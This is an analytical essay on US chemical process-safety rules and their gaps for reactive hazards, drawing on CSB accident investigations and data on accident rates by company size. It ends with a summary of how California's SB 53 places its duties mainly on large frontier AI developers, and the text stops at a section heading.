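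The CSB concluded that more than 90% of the accidents involved hazards already described in publicly available literature. T2 was unusual because investigators found no published warning about its process beyond a hint in an old patent. Information on causes was available for only 37 of the 167 accidents in the study. Of those 37, 16 involved an inadequate evaluation of the hazard, 9 a failure to identify it, and only one a previously unknown hazard.

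### The CSB's advice and the objections to it

The CSB's *Incident Data* (2003) records that the board unanimously approved 18 recommendations in September 2002. In the most important one, the board asked OSHA to extend PSM to hazards that arise from combinations of chemicals and from the conditions of a particular process. The board also wanted hazard analyses to consider how quickly a reaction could produce heat and gas, and how hot the mixture could safely get. It asked EPA to cover reactive hazards that could seriously affect the public, and to seek more authority from Congress if necessary.

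The hard part was to write a coverage trigger that a company and an inspector could apply in the same way. One option was to cover any mixture whose reaction could release more than a set amount of heat, such as 100 calories per gram. If none of the heat escapes, the temperature rises by

ΔT = Q/c,

where Q is the heat released per gram and c is the heat needed to warm one gram by 1°C. Many organic liquids have a c of about 0.5 calories, so 100 calories per gram would heat them by about 200°C. That is enough to boil most solvents or to start a second reaction like the one at T2.

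Measuring the heat a reaction releases works well for identifying runaway reactions, but it misses some other dangers. In March 2001, three workers at a BP Amoco plastics plant in Augusta, Georgia, were opening a waste tank when it burst and killed them. The plastic inside had been decomposing and giving off gas, which could not escape because hardened plastic had blocked the vents. The decomposition absorbed heat instead of releasing it. The CSB suggested that testing for both heat and pressure might work better than testing for heat alone.

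New Jersey was already considering a trigger of this kind for its chemical safety law. A process would be covered if its reaction could release 100 calories per gram and it held enough material to produce a pressure wave of 2.3 pounds per square inch at 100 metres. The total energy is the mass multiplied by the heat per gram, so a mixture that releases 400 calories per gram would reach the pressure threshold with roughly a quarter of the mass needed at 100 calories per gram. New Jersey adopted rules along these lines in 2003, which is good evidence that a law can define a reactive hazard.

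Another option was to require companies to evaluate their own processes, and to apply the full rule only to those whose evaluation showed that a catastrophe was possible. The CSB mentioned number of employees as one criterion for deciding which companies would have to do this evaluation. The approach is flexible, but it depends on the evaluators recognising the hazard. T2's owners might well have evaluated their process, found nothing alarming and concluded that the full rule did not apply to them.

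The United Kingdom's "safety case" system deals with this by requiring the operator of a major hazard site to explain in detail why the site is safe, and requiring the regulator to examine the explanation. The regulator therefore needs enough chemists and engineers to read these reports properly.

EPA did less, partly because it interpreted the Clean Air Act as requiring a list of named substances, which would rule out covering a whole class. When it drew up the RMP list in the 1990s, it also concluded that there was "insufficient technical information for developing criteria for identifying reactive substances". Reactivity depends so much on conditions at the site that EPA could not identify reactive substances by a property of the chemical alone, the way it had identified toxic and flammable ones.

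OSHA had more freedom because PSM already covers flammable liquids and gases as a class. Six labor unions petitioned it for an emergency revision after the Napp explosion, and in 1997 a joint OSHA and EPA investigation recommended that both agencies consider adding reactive substances to their lists. OSHA put the issue on its agenda in May 2001 and withdrew it that December. A year after the CSB's recommendations, EHS Today's *Reactive Hazards* (2003) reported that neither agency had decided whether to adopt them.

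The Chemical Manufacturers Association and the American Petroleum Institute made the main industry objections in February 1996, when they wrote to OSHA about the unions' petition. They argued that PSM was working well and that the proposed expansion would greatly increase costs without substantial benefits. They also said small businesses would bear much of the extra cost. They had looked at several other ways to regulate reactive chemicals and thought each had technical difficulties, significant costs and little benefit.

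The point about small businesses is a serious one. A hazard analysis needs people with several kinds of expertise, and a firm with a dozen employees may have to hire most of them. The burden is heaviest for a contract manufacturer that often changes products, because each new product may need a new analysis, though the analysis is also most useful when a product is new. The 1996 letter is less persuasive on benefits, because it came six years before anyone counted the accidents that PSM's list missed.

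Regulators can reduce the burden without exempting firms just for being small. The CSB suggested exempting processes whose operators could show that even a reasonable worst case would not be catastrophic, for example because the vessel could contain it. RMP and the European rules of the time already had similar exemptions. EHS Today's *Reactive Chemical Hazards* (2002) reported that the CSB's package of proposals initially won praise from both industry and labor groups.

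### Where size makes a difference

US chemical regulation concentrates on large amounts of known chemicals rather than on large companies. Neither PSM nor RMP exempts small companies, but their threshold quantities favour sites that hold less. RMP covers roughly 12,000 sites, many of which are farm suppliers with ammonia tanks or water-treatment works that use chlorine. A handful of people can run such a site, while a large company can have a plant that falls below every threshold.

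Quantity thresholds make sense because a smaller release usually reaches fewer people, and a firm that cuts its stock to get below one has often made its site safer. They work less well when the danger comes from how fast a process can release energy, or when a modest amount of gas escapes in a room full of workers.

The European Union's rules tighten more gradually as quantities rise. The EU's Seveso III Directive, named after an Italian town near a chemical plant that released dioxin in 1976, has two tiers. A site with 10 tonnes of chlorine is in the lower tier and must notify the authorities and write a policy for preventing major accidents. At 25 tonnes it enters the upper tier and must also produce a detailed safety report and an internal emergency plan. By default, inspectors must visit upper-tier sites every year and lower-tier sites every three years.

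A European site cannot stay outside the rules simply by spreading its stock across several chemicals. If it holds amounts q₁, q₂ and so on, and the corresponding thresholds are Q₁, Q₂ and so on, the rules apply to chemicals with the same broad type of hazard when

q₁/Q₁ + q₂/Q₂ + … ≥ 1.

For example, 6 tonnes of chlorine is 0.6 of its lower-tier threshold of 10 tonnes, and 10 tonnes of bromine is 0.5 of its threshold of 20 tonnes. Neither would bring a site into the lower tier alone, but together they would, because the fractions add up to 1.1. PSM and RMP instead compare each toxic chemical only with its own threshold.

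The directive also counts dangerous substances that an operator could reasonably foresee producing if a process went out of control. This partly covers reactive hazards, but only if somebody foresees the reaction. It would apply to an accident like the one at Whitehall if the quantities were large enough. A site below the lower tier has none of these duties, however violent its chemistry is.

In the United States, the clearest advantage for very small employers is in inspections. Since the 1970s, Congress has used a condition on OSHA's annual funding to bar it from making routine safety inspections of employers with ten or fewer workers in industries with low injury rates. OSHA can still respond to complaints, imminent dangers and deaths, among other things. These employers must still follow PSM if it applies to them, so the condition limits enforcement, not coverage. T2 had 12 employees,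 slightly too many to qualify.

An industry's injury rate is a poor measure of its potential for catastrophe. Injury rates mostly reflect falls, strains and cuts, because explosions are rare. A plant can go years without losing a working day to injury and still have a reactor that could destroy the neighbourhood, as T2's nearly did. The Obama administration asked Congress to let OSHA make planned inspections of very small employers whose chemicals could cause a catastrophe, but Congress kept the limit on such inspections.

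Inspection priorities can make a gap in a chemical list worse. Under its national inspection program for chemical plants, OSHA chooses targets largely from sites that have filed risk management plans and from its own records of PSM inspections. This makes sense for enforcing PSM, but a company with an unlisted reactive process may have filed no plan and never been inspected, so it is unlikely to be selected.

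### What the general duty clauses demand

A firm outside both rules is still subject to OSHA's and EPA's general duty clauses. OSHA's clause applies only where there is a feasible way to reduce the hazard. EPA's clause can cover unlisted reactive chemicals because, according to a Senate report on the law, a substance can count as extremely hazardous because of its reactivity.

For a small manufacturer, these duties should mean at least searching the literature before making a new product, and testing the reaction if the search leaves doubts. The search need not cost much. The CSB pointed to standard handbooks and to the Chemical Reactivity Worksheet, a free government program that predicts whether two chemicals will react dangerously. Yet five of the nine companies in its main survey considered such computer tools "not valuable". In a separate survey of a trade association with 300 members,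 many of them small or medium-sized, only two of the ten companies that replied used reactivity test data to identify hazards. Ten replies are too few to support firm conclusions about the industry, and the companies that replied were presumably among the more interested.

Agencies find the clauses hard to use before an accident. OSHA has to prove that a hazard was "recognized", and one of the best ways to do that is to cite an agreed industry standard. OSHA told the CSB in 2001 that it had found no such standard for managing reactive hazards. EPA can order a company to act when it finds an imminent and substantial danger, but by 2002 it had used that power only once for a reactive hazard.

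Since a firm covered only by a general duty files no plan, an inspector may not even know that it has a dangerous process. An explosion removes most of these difficulties, because the agency then knows where the plant is and has proof that the hazard was serious. Heavy penalties tend to follow under any rule. *Mass Casualty Explosions Bring Record Penalties* (Barab, 2026) describes record penalties after two recent accidents, including the tank failure that killed 11 workers at the paper mill in Longview, Washington.

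### Six accidents compared

The table sorts six accidents by company size and by what happened with the rules. The CSB investigated all six. These examples are not a representative sample.

| Accident | Company | On a list? | Did PSM or RMP apply? | Did the company comply? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Morton International, New Jersey, 1998 | Large | No | No | No specific rule to follow |
| Concept Sciences, Pennsylvania, 1999 | Small | On PSM's list, not RMP's | PSM, if the process held enough | Its hazard evaluation was inadequate |
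| MFG Chemical, Georgia, 2004 | Small | On RMP's list, and flammable under PSM | Both | No |
| Synthron, North Carolina, 2006 | Small plant in an international group | No, but it used flammable solvents | Unclear; PSM depended on the weight of flammable liquid | Unclear |
| Optima Belle, West Virginia, 2020 | Contract manufacturer, much smaller than Morton | No | No | No specific rule to follow |
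| Catalyst Refiners, West Virginia, 2026 | Subsidiary of a company with several sites | Not at the strength it held | Probably neither | Probably no specific rule to follow |

Morton is the best test of whether company size explains the gap, and it suggests that size does not. The two main ingredients in Morton's process had no NFPA rating, so OSHA had not listed them. Morton had far more resources than T2, but its reactive process fell outside the rules for the same reason. The CSB found that Morton had neither evaluated the hazard properly nor communicated it, and that plant staff did not know a runaway reaction was possible. A large company may have more people who could spot the problem, but it also has to get their knowledge to the workers at the kettle.

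OSHA had already listed hydroxylamine as hazardous when a tank of it exploded at Concept Sciences, killing four employees and a worker at a neighbouring business. The company was making its first full-scale batch of the chemical, which is known to explode at high concentrations. The last recorded concentration in the tank was 86%, well above the 50% solution the company was trying to make and slightly above a level at which researchers had shown it could explode. The CSB found that the danger was known, but the company did not apply that knowledge to its equipment and instructions.

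The MFG Chemical accident is an even clearer example of rules that applied but did not help. The company was making its first production batch of a new chemical in Dalton, Georgia, when the reaction ran away and released allyl alcohol, a toxic and flammable liquid. More than 150 people went to hospital. Allyl alcohol was on EPA's list, but the CSB found that the company had put neither PSM nor RMP in place before starting production. Extending the rules to more companies would have made no difference here, but an inspection might have.

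At Synthron, managers enlarged a batch of polymer to fill an order, and the reaction produced more heat than the reactor could remove. Solvent vapour escaped into the building and exploded, killing one worker and injuring 14. The decision to enlarge the batch was much like T2's decision to increase its batch size without a proper review. The plant was small but belonged to an international group, so whether Synthron counts as a small operator depends on whether one counts staff at the site or across the group.

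Optima Belle was drying a chlorine-based sanitising compound for another company when the compound decomposed and the dryer exploded, killing a worker. The compound was not on either list. In its 2023 report, the CSB again called on OSHA and EPA to cover reactive hazards, more than 20 years after first doing so.

The CSB's *Fatal Toxic Hydrogen Sulfide Release at Catalyst Refiners, Inc* (2026) describes an accident on April 22, 2026, while the company was closing its silver-recovery plant in Institute, West Virginia. Employees were disposing of leftover chemicals by pumping them into a wastewater tank, without a written procedure. They added a metal-treatment solution containing sodium trithiocarbonate, then diluted nitric acid, and a fog containing hydrogen sulfide formed over the tank. The same gas had killed the driver at Whitehall Leather. Two workers who had not taken part in the disposal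 went towards the tank, one of them to pull out an unconscious supervisor, and both died.

The CSB had not reported by August whether PSM or RMP applied, but it seems unlikely that either did. PSM lists nitric acid only at 94.5% or more, and RMP only at 80% or more. The acid at Catalyst Refiners was 67% before workers added a roughly equal volume of water. Hydrogen sulfide is on both lists, but PSM's threshold is 1,500 pounds, and the plant was not meant to produce any.

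By a rough calculation, the accident fell well short of that threshold. The solution came from a 275-gallon container, which would hold about 2,300 pounds of water. Suppose the contents had been twice as dense as water and pure sodium trithiocarbonate rather than a solution. Acid releases one molecule of hydrogen sulfide from each molecule of the compound, or about 22% of its weight, so the full container could have produced about 1,000 pounds of gas. The release that killed two people and seriously injured four must have been much smaller, because the employee operating the pump stopped it soon after the fog appeared.

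A lower threshold might not have helped much. The simplest protection would have been a procedure for keeping the acid away from the other solution, whose safety data sheet said it was incompatible with strong acids. According to the CSB's *U.S. Chemical Safety Board Issues Update on Investigation* (2026), the company did not provide gas monitors, and the filters in the respirators that investigators found could not stop the gas.

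In these six cases, no company escaped PSM or RMP because it had too few employees. Gaps in the chemical lists left out Morton and Optima Belle, and probably Catalyst Refiners. Better lists would have made little difference at MFG Chemical and Concept Sciences, whose chemicals were already listed. Limited money and expertise may help explain why some of these companies failed to recognise a hazard or follow a rule, but that is different from the law exempting them because of their size.

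### The rules in late 2026

OSHA has never made the change the CSB asked for in 2002. It invited comments on extending PSM to more reactive hazards in 2013 and held a public meeting on possible changes in 2022.

EPA's repeated changes to RMP have mostly altered what covered sites must do. It added requirements in 2017, repealed several of the major ones in 2019 and expanded the rule again in 2024. A February 2026 proposal would reverse part of that expansion, and it seems to have still been pending in early December. The Office of Management and Budget lists estimated savings of about $235 million to $242 million a year. According to the same entry, the proposal would not address accidental releases of substances RMP does not regulate. A company with T2's process would therefore be in the same position whether or not EPA finishes the revision.

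AIHA's *EPA Proposes to Amend Risk Management Program Regulations* (2026) lists reducing burdens and bringing RMP back into line with PSM among the agency's reasons. EPA also wants to remove requirements that lack specific data showing they have reduced, or would reduce, accidental releases. Asking for evidence is reasonable, but this test is hard for rules against rare disasters to meet. Few sites have a serious accident in any given year, so even a useful requirement could take a long time to have a measurable effect. The 2002 study also found that most reactive accidents were missing from EPA's own records.

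The Trump administration wants to close the CSB, but Congress decides whether to fund it. The board has run on roughly 14 million dollars a year, a small fraction of the savings that EPA expects from its proposal. It is still working, and the CSB's *Current Investigations* includes both the Longview tank failure and the Catalyst Refiners release.

Keeping the board open would not give it any power over the companies it investigates. Occupational Health & Safety's *CSB Says Company Has Not Acted on Recommendations* (2026) describes the board's efforts to get a response from Yenkin-Majestic, whose resin plant in Columbus, Ohio, exploded in 2021. After the company pleaded guilty to a federal criminal charge over the accident, the board wrote to it again about the recommendations and again got no reply.

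## Whether small chemical operators are more dangerous than large ones

PSM and RMP make no exception for small companies, but lawmakers might have reason to treat small companies differently if they were more or less dangerous than large ones. US accident records can support either conclusion, depending on whether one counts accidents per worker or per site.

### Accidents per worker and per site

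Mannan, West and colleagues (2004), in *Process Safety Issues for Small Businesses*, grouped about 14,000 US sites by number of employees. Using the accident histories that sites filed under RMP for 1994 to 1999, they counted releases that had consequences, such as an injury or an evacuation. Per worker, sites with 1 to 25 employees had 47 times as many such releases as sites with 1,500 or more, and 17 times as many injuries.

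Small sites had more releases in total but fewer per site than large ones. The 8,136 sites with 1 to 25 employees had 306 releases, or about 4 for every 100 sites. The 192 sites with 1,500 or more employees had 80 releases, or about 42 for every 100 sites. The table gives the counts from Mannan and colleagues and the two rates calculated from them.

| Employees | Sites | Releases | Releases per 100 sites | Releases per 10,000 workers | Deaths |
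|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–25 | 8,136 | 306 | 3.8 | 42.3 | 3 |
| 26–99 | 1,959 | 221 | 11.3 | 21.9 | 2 |
| 100–199 | 934 | 184 | 19.7 | 14.1 | 4 |
| 200–399 | 889 | 264 | 29.7 | 10.6 | 15 |
| 400–599 | 441 | 158 | 35.8 | 7.4 | 2 |
| 600–999 | 407 | 142 | 34.9 | 4.6 | 6 |
| 1,000–1,499 | 205 | 109 | 53.2 | 4.5 | 1 |
| 1,500 or more | 192 | 80 | 41.7 | 0.9 | 0 |

The two rates are linked by a simple formula:

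releases per worker = releases per site ÷ workers per site.

The smallest sites averaged 9 employees and the largest about 4,600, roughly 520 times as many. The largest sites had only 11 times as many releases each, so the smallest sites had about 47 times as many releases per employee (520 divided by 11). That difference mostly reflects how many people the largest sites employ.

The top group includes people who work nowhere near a chemical process. Kleindorfer, Lowe and colleagues (2007), in *Accident Epidemiology and the RMP Rule*, checked unusual staff numbers with EPA and learned that all 14 sites reporting more than 15,000 employees were military bases. The bases had at least 210,000 employees, nearly a quarter of the workers in the top group. If none of the 80 releases happened at a base, leaving the bases out would cut the ratio from 47 to 36 or less. The filing instructions also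 excluded contract workers from employee counts, so a plant that relies on contractors looks more dangerous per worker than it is.

At the other extreme, 912 sites reported no employees. Some were farm stores staffed for only part of the year. Together, the 912 sites had 14 releases, which forced 775 people to evacuate. A rate per worker can't be calculated for these sites because it would require dividing by zero.

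Sites with 1 to 25 employees made up 58% of the sites in the data. They had 3% of the workers, 21% of the releases and 9% of the deaths. The share of deaths is very uncertain because it comes from 3 deaths out of 33. The T2 explosion killed four people, so counting it would have more than doubled the deaths at small sites.

### Which rate matters to whom

Someone deciding where to work would want the rate per worker. Over the five years, the smallest sites had about one injury for every 190 workers, and the largest had about one for every 3,200. These figures probably overstate the danger to employees somewhat, because the injury column also counts hospital admissions and seems to include members of the public. They are also less useful to the people most at risk, those who handle chemicals, because they count all workers together. Accountants at a large refinery, for example, lower its injury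 rate without making its operators any safer. The data do not show how many people at each site handled chemicals.

For neighbours, the accident rate per site and how far the effects of a release spread are more relevant than the accident rate per employee. Medium-sized sites look worst when we count the people affected per site. Over the five years, about 2 people had to evacuate or shelter indoors for each site with 1 to 25 employees, compared with 16 for each of the largest sites and 81 for each site with 100 to 599 employees.

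A few accidents can dominate such averages. In October 1995, poisonous vapours escaped from a railway tank car at Gaylord Chemical's plant in Bogalusa, Louisiana. That accident accounts for 4,624 of the roughly 6,000 cases of medical treatment in the data. The plant must have had between 26 and 99 employees, because no other size group had that many cases in total.

Large sites have on average about 11 times as many releases as small ones, so an inspector covers more releases by visiting a large site. But a large site also takes longer to inspect. Kleindorfer and colleagues found that preparing the RMP filing took some small companies about 200 hours and some large sites nearly 3,000. If inspection times differed by the same factor of 15, an hour spent at small sites would cover about a third more releases than an hour at the largest ones. This is only a rough guess, but it shows that the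 release rate per site is not enough to decide where to inspect.

A site's past accidents may be a better guide to its danger than its size. The American Chemistry Council, which represents chemical manufacturers, analysed ten years of EPA data and found that 6.8% of chemical manufacturing sites had most of the industry's accidents. It counted 530 accidents, 371 of them at the 99 sites that had two or more. An industry group has an interest in blaming a few bad performers, but the pattern is plausible, and an inspector could use it. However, the pattern would not have led anyone to T2, because its early runaway reactions never entered EPA's records.

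### Firms missing from the data

The main weakness of all these figures is that they include only sites covered by RMP, so they would leave out both T2 and its explosion. Even a covered site has to report an accident only if it involves a listed chemical in a covered process. At least 60% of the reactive accidents in the CSB's study involved chemicals outside RMP, so the data probably miss most reactive accidents at companies of any size.

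The coverage threshold also distorts the comparison between the sites in the data. A business with nine employees is included only if it holds a large amount of a dangerous chemical. The threshold for chlorine is 2,500 pounds, which is about 280 pounds per worker at the average small site but about half a pound per worker at the average site in the largest group. Many small businesses hold less than the threshold, and including their workers would lower the small-site rate. Part of the 47-fold difference therefore comes from how the rule selects sites.

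The number of missing sites is hard to estimate. EPA originally expected more than 66,000 sites to file, but only about 15,000 did in 1999 and 2000. Kleindorfer and colleagues explain that Congress exempted fuel that sites use themselves or sell to the public, which removed about half of the expected sites. Others reduced their stocks to get below the thresholds, and some may have ignored the rule.

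These missing sites could be safer than the ones that filed, since many of them hold smaller amounts of chemicals. But Kleindorfer and colleagues worry that some companies cut their stocks only to avoid the extra work, and that their managers may have cared less about process safety.

Sites continued to leave, and the total fell to 12,065 in the 2004–2005 round of filings. Of the 1,387 departing sites that gave a reason, 58% had moved to unlisted chemicals or reduced their stocks below the thresholds. Some of these changes improved safety, for example when a waterworks replaced chlorine gas with bleach. But a manufacturer could replace a listed chemical with an unlisted one that reacts violently, and its accidents would then no longer appear in the data. By the end of 2005, another 1,165 sites had neither filed again nor told EPA they were leaving.

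### Separating size from hazard

Large sites tend to have more chemicals as well as more people, so comparing sites by staff numbers alone does not separate their effects. Elliott, Kleindorfer and Lowe (2003), in *The Role of Hazardousness and Regulatory Practice in the Accidental Release*, looked at both chemicals and staff numbers, using the first round of RMP filings. The chance of at least one accident in five years rose from under 3% at sites with fewer than 10 employees to nearly 30% at sites with about 1,000, then levelled off.

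They also gave each site a hazard score. If a site's largest stocks of its listed chemicals are q₁, q₂ and so on, and the RMP thresholds are Q₁, Q₂ and so on, the score is

H = log₂(q₁/Q₁) + log₂(q₂/Q₂) + …

Doubling the stock of one chemical adds 1 to the score. A site scores 5 if it holds one chemical at 32 times its threshold, or five chemicals each at twice its threshold. The chance of an accident was below 4% for sites scoring under 5 and about 40% for those scoring 50 to 150. It approached 100% at scores of 300 to 400, though few sites scored that high.

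Kleindorfer and colleagues reviewed this work and concluded that it is "not the small facilities per se" that cause most accidents. They thought a site's hazard, combined with its size and location, explained the accident rates better. This seems right for the sites in the data. But the hazard score counts only listed chemicals, and T2's reactor would have added nothing to it.

The same analysis found that sites under PSM had a much higher risk of accidents than other RMP sites. Size and the hazard score explained only about half of the difference. The rest is probably because PSM applies to more dangerous processes and the score does not capture everything that makes them dangerous, not because PSM causes accidents.

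*Drivers of accident preparedness and safety* (Kleindorfer, Elliott and colleagues, 2004) examined the size of the company that owns a site, using data on 2,023 sites belonging to 306 parent companies with public accounts. After adjusting for each site's staff and hazard score, it found that each extra billion dollars in the parent's sales was associated with a 1.9% lower risk of an accident at the site. Each doubling of the parent's debt-to-equity ratio was associated with a 12% higher risk of injury.

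Their explanation is that a company with large sales has more to lose from a disruption, while a heavily indebted one has less reason to worry about distant losses that would fall mostly on its creditors. The pattern is some evidence that richer companies run safer sites, but every company in the sample was large enough to publish its accounts, so it may not extend to a firm with a dozen employees.

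Very small firms may even be safer than small branches of larger ones. Safety+Health's *Safety at small businesses* describes research by John Mendeloff on workplace deaths over ten years. Manufacturers with a single site and fewer than 20 employees had 3.4 deaths per 100,000 workers. Sites of the same size that belonged to firms with 20 to 50 employees had 21.7, more than six times the rate. The pattern was similar for all sites with fewer than 100 employees. Among bigger sites, those that belonged to larger firms had lower death rates.

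Perhaps the owner of a single-site firm is more often there to notice problems. But these deaths came from all kinds of accidents, including many that had nothing to do with chemicals, and a small manufacturer's everyday injury record is a poor guide to its risk of a chemical disaster. Elliott, Kleindorfer and colleagues (2008), in *Linking OII and RMP data*, matched sites' ordinary injury and illness rates with their RMP accidents. Sites that had serious chemical accidents tended to have fewer everyday injuries than other sites, but after adjusting for how hazardous the sites were, the researchers found no statistically significant link in either direction.

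More recently, in 2026, the trade magazine Painting & Coating Industry covered an increase in US accidents reported to the CSB. A group representing government environmental staff cited the increase as a reason to keep federal protections. The magazine noted that the CSB's data do not identify a single cause, and an increase in the total cannot show whether small or large companies are responsible.

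### South Korea and China

Under South Korea's version of PSM, the government reviews each site's safety report and then grades how well the site carries it out. *Evaluating the Efficiency of the Process Safety Management System* (Yoo and Shim, 2023) analysed 130 major accidents at covered sites between 2005 and 2021. Sites with fewer than 100 employees had 47 of them (36%), which Yoo and Shim took as a sign that small and medium-sized companies have a higher accident rate than large ones.

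By their own figures, however, larger sites had more accidents, at least per site. In 2021, 1,113 of the 1,814 graded sites (61%) had fewer than 100 employees. Dividing accidents by graded sites gives about 4 accidents per 100 sites with fewer than 100 employees, 8 per 100 sites with 100 to 299, and 18 per 100 sites with 300 or more.

This division is imperfect because many small sites joined the system only after Korea expanded it in 2014 and 2015, so they had fewer years in which to record an accident. But even if every small site joined in 2015 and every site with at least 300 employees was there from the start, the large sites would still have the higher rate, at about 1.1 accidents per 100 sites a year against 0.6 for the small ones. Small sites probably have the higher rate per worker, as they do in the United States, but the study does not give the staff totals needed to check.

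The grades are stronger evidence of a problem at small firms. Two-thirds of the sites with fewer than 100 employees received one of the two lowest of the four grades, compared with about a third of those with more than 500. Small Korean sites seem to manage safety worse but have fewer accidents each. They may have fewer accidents because they have less that can go wrong, in which case a low accident rate would not prove good management.

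The available evidence on China is more about which firms the rules cover than about accident rates. *Comparison of Global PSM Regulations* (Temme, Patel and Shetye, 2024), a report by students at Purdue University, states that most Chinese chemical companies are small or medium-sized. China's process safety requirements depend on threshold quantities, so they leave out many of these firms, especially in industries such as pharmaceuticals. The government encourages small firms to move into chemical industrial parks, where they can share the cost of safety and environmental management.

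Temme and colleagues also found more deaths per accident in China and India than in the other countries they compared, and suggested that small firms' lack of resources might be one reason. But their data were heavily weighted towards the United States and Europe. If only the worst Chinese and Indian accidents were included, deaths per accident there would look high regardless of company size.

### Why small operators miss hazards

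The Korean grades suggest that small firms find process safety harder, and Mannan and colleagues offer several reasons, the first of which is staffing. In a small company, one person may be responsible for process safety, environmental rules, workers' health and quality control, and sometimes operations or maintenance too. That person can rarely leave the plant for a formal course, even if the company can afford one, and there may be nobody else on site who knows enough to spot what they have missed.

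Much of the available safety advice does not suit small companies. Mannan and colleagues describe official guidance as too legalistic or too general, and note that equipment vendors can be biased. Safety data sheets often contain so many warnings that it is hard to pick out the hazard that could destroy the plant. Guidance written for large companies can involve heavy documentation or expensive software. Mannan and colleagues think managers of small firms care about safety but often see formal process safety programs as something for big companies.

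Small firms also have fewer contacts through which a warning might reach them. A 1999 survey asked small and medium-sized firms in the chemical and oil industries about the "Y2K" computer problem. Of those that responded, 79% had never received a survey on that or anything similar, and almost none took an active part in a professional or trade association. A firm with so few outside contacts would probably also miss news of an accident at a similar plant, although the survey was not about chemical hazards.

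Not being covered by a rule can make the lack of knowledge worse. Many specialty chemical companies make small batches and fall below PSM's thresholds. Mannan and colleagues argue that senior managers take this as a sign that the hazards are not serious, so they don't budget for a proper safety program. Among sites that filed under RMP, PSM also covered only about a third of those with up to 25 employees, compared with 72% of those with 26 to 50.

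These explanations are plausible and fit what happened at T2, but Mannan and colleagues based them mostly on their experience of working with small firms and did not measure how much each one contributes to accidents. The 1998 accident at Morton's plant also showed that ignorance is not confined to small firms.

### Making chemicals for other companies

According to Mannan and colleagues, a small company may run a hazardous process under contract for a large corporation that has stopped using the process, or never adopted it, because of the risk. If the process then explodes, the accident counts against the small firm. The large company's record improves, even though its demand for the product created the risk. A comparison of accident rates by company size would then partly reflect how dangerous each company's work is, not just how safely the company does it.

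The paper gives no figures for how often this happens, but it describes the problem in more detail for toll producers, which process chemicals for other companies for a fee. These firms usually specialise in one kind of operation, such as distilling, filtering or blending. When business is slow, some accept jobs that push the limits of their knowledge and of what their equipment can safely contain. Few have much of a laboratory, so they depend on the customer for safety information.

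This can work if the customer is a large chemical company that has tested the process thoroughly. It is much riskier if the customer is an entrepreneur with a new product and only basic safety data. Even a well-informed customer may not prevent an accident, as the explosion at Napp Technologies showed.

Toll producers can also miss changes that affect their whole industry. Mannan and colleagues recall a project to blend silica for filters. Very few of the powder-processing firms they dealt with knew that federal regulators had designated crystalline silica as a carcinogen, which meant that workers needed more protection and training. A firm that missed a published fact about a common material would be even less likely to discover an unpublished hazard in a customer's new reaction.

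The customer can often prevent such accidents more easily than a regulator can, because it knows what it is ordering and can refuse to place the order until someone has tested the process. But it may have hired a contractor because it did not want to deal with the hazard itself, and a contractor that insists on expensive tests risks losing the job to a cheaper rival.

### Smaller stocks and familiar chemicals

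A typical small site, by contrast, stores ammonia or chlorine rather than making new chemicals from it. More than 70% of the RMP sites with up to 25 employees were wholesalers, waterworks or sewage works, and many of the wholesalers were farm suppliers. Mannan and colleagues drew up a short list of common materials, including ammonia, chlorine, propane and sulfur dioxide, that covered more than 95% of the chemicals in use at these small sites.

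Familiar chemicals can still kill people. Mannan and colleagues describe a series of chlorine releases at unattended water-treatment stations, where some contractors used untrained workers. Buying cheap parts online added to the danger, because a gasket or metal that works elsewhere may not withstand chlorine. But thousands of sites share these hazards, so an agency or trade association can write one clear set of instructions for them all. Mannan and colleagues recommend this kind of tailored guidance, along with practical drills in place of some paperwork.

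Such guidance would do much less for small chemical manufacturers, which made up about 6% of the smallest sites. About a quarter of the chemicals they used were not on the list of common ones, and at manufacturers with 26 to 50 employees, about half were not. The low accident rate per site in the first group therefore mostly reflects farm suppliers and waterworks. A small firm scaling up a new reaction could be far more dangerous than that average suggests, even if it keeps less material on site than a waterworks.

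## How frontier AI rules single out large developers

The US chemical rules apply regardless of company size, but the laws on catastrophic risk from AI in California, New York and Illinois place most of their duties on the largest developers. A bill in Congress would create similar tiers nationwide. The European Union has a lower compute threshold and no revenue test.

### Who owes which duties in California

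California's SB 53, which became law in September 2025, defines two categories of developer, one within the other. A company is a frontier developer if it has trained, or started to train, a foundation model with more than 10^26 FLOP, counting any later fine-tuning. A foundation model must be trained on broad data, designed for general output, and adaptable to many different tasks. A frontier developer is also a large frontier developer if it and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year.

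A developer's affiliates are the companies that control it, that it controls, or that have the same owner. A developer owned by a technology giant therefore counts as large even if it earns nothing itself. But an outside investor is an affiliate only if it controls the developer, so raising billions of dollars does not by itself make a developer large.

Summaries of the law differ on which companies have which duties, so the table follows the legal text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025).

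| Subject | Every frontier developer | Extra for large frontier developers |
|---|---|---|
| Public report on a new model | Release date, languages, types of output, intended uses, restrictions and contact details | Summaries of risk assessments, their results and the role of outside evaluators |
| Safety plan | None | Write, publish and follow one, and review it every year |
| Critical safety incidents | Tell the state within 15 days, or a suitable authority within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger | Nothing extra |
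| Models used inside the company | None | Send the state a summary of any risk assessment, normally every three months |
| Public statements | No materially false or misleading claims about catastrophic risk | No such claims about following the safety plan |
| Whistleblowers | No retaliation against safety staff who report a serious danger | An anonymous channel for internal reports |
| Civil penalty under the act | None | Up to $1 million per violation |

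AGORA, an online archive of AI laws, lists transparency reports in its summary of the law as a duty of large frontier developers, but the law requires every frontier developer to publish one. The mistake is less serious than it sounds, because a smaller developer's report does not have to mention safety.

A frontier developer with 400 million dollars in revenue breaks SB 53 if it conceals a critical safety incident, but the act's civil penalty does not apply to it. Most of the duties the act places on smaller frontier developers carry no fine. Safety staff can still sue any frontier developer that retaliates against them, and other laws still apply.

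The law also defines a catastrophe narrowly. A single incident must kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or destroy more than $1 billion of property. In that incident, a model must also help to make a weapon of mass destruction, commit a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escape control. The T2 explosion, which killed or injured 36 people, would have been too small to qualify.

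California's legislators knew that they were leaving out smaller companies. In the act's findings, they listed "avoiding burdening smaller companies behind the frontier" as an aim, but acknowledged that such companies' models may pose significant catastrophic risk in the future and that the state may then need another law. Governor Newsom had similarly warned about small models when he vetoed SB 1047.

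The act has the California Department of Technology review its definitions every year. The department must make its first recommendations by January 1, 2027, and it took public comments until June 2026. It can recommend broadening or narrowing the definitions, but only the legislature can change them. The department's instructions also tie the definitions to models "at the frontier" and to "well-resourced" developers, which makes it awkward to recommend covering a small company with a dangerous model.

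### New York and Illinois

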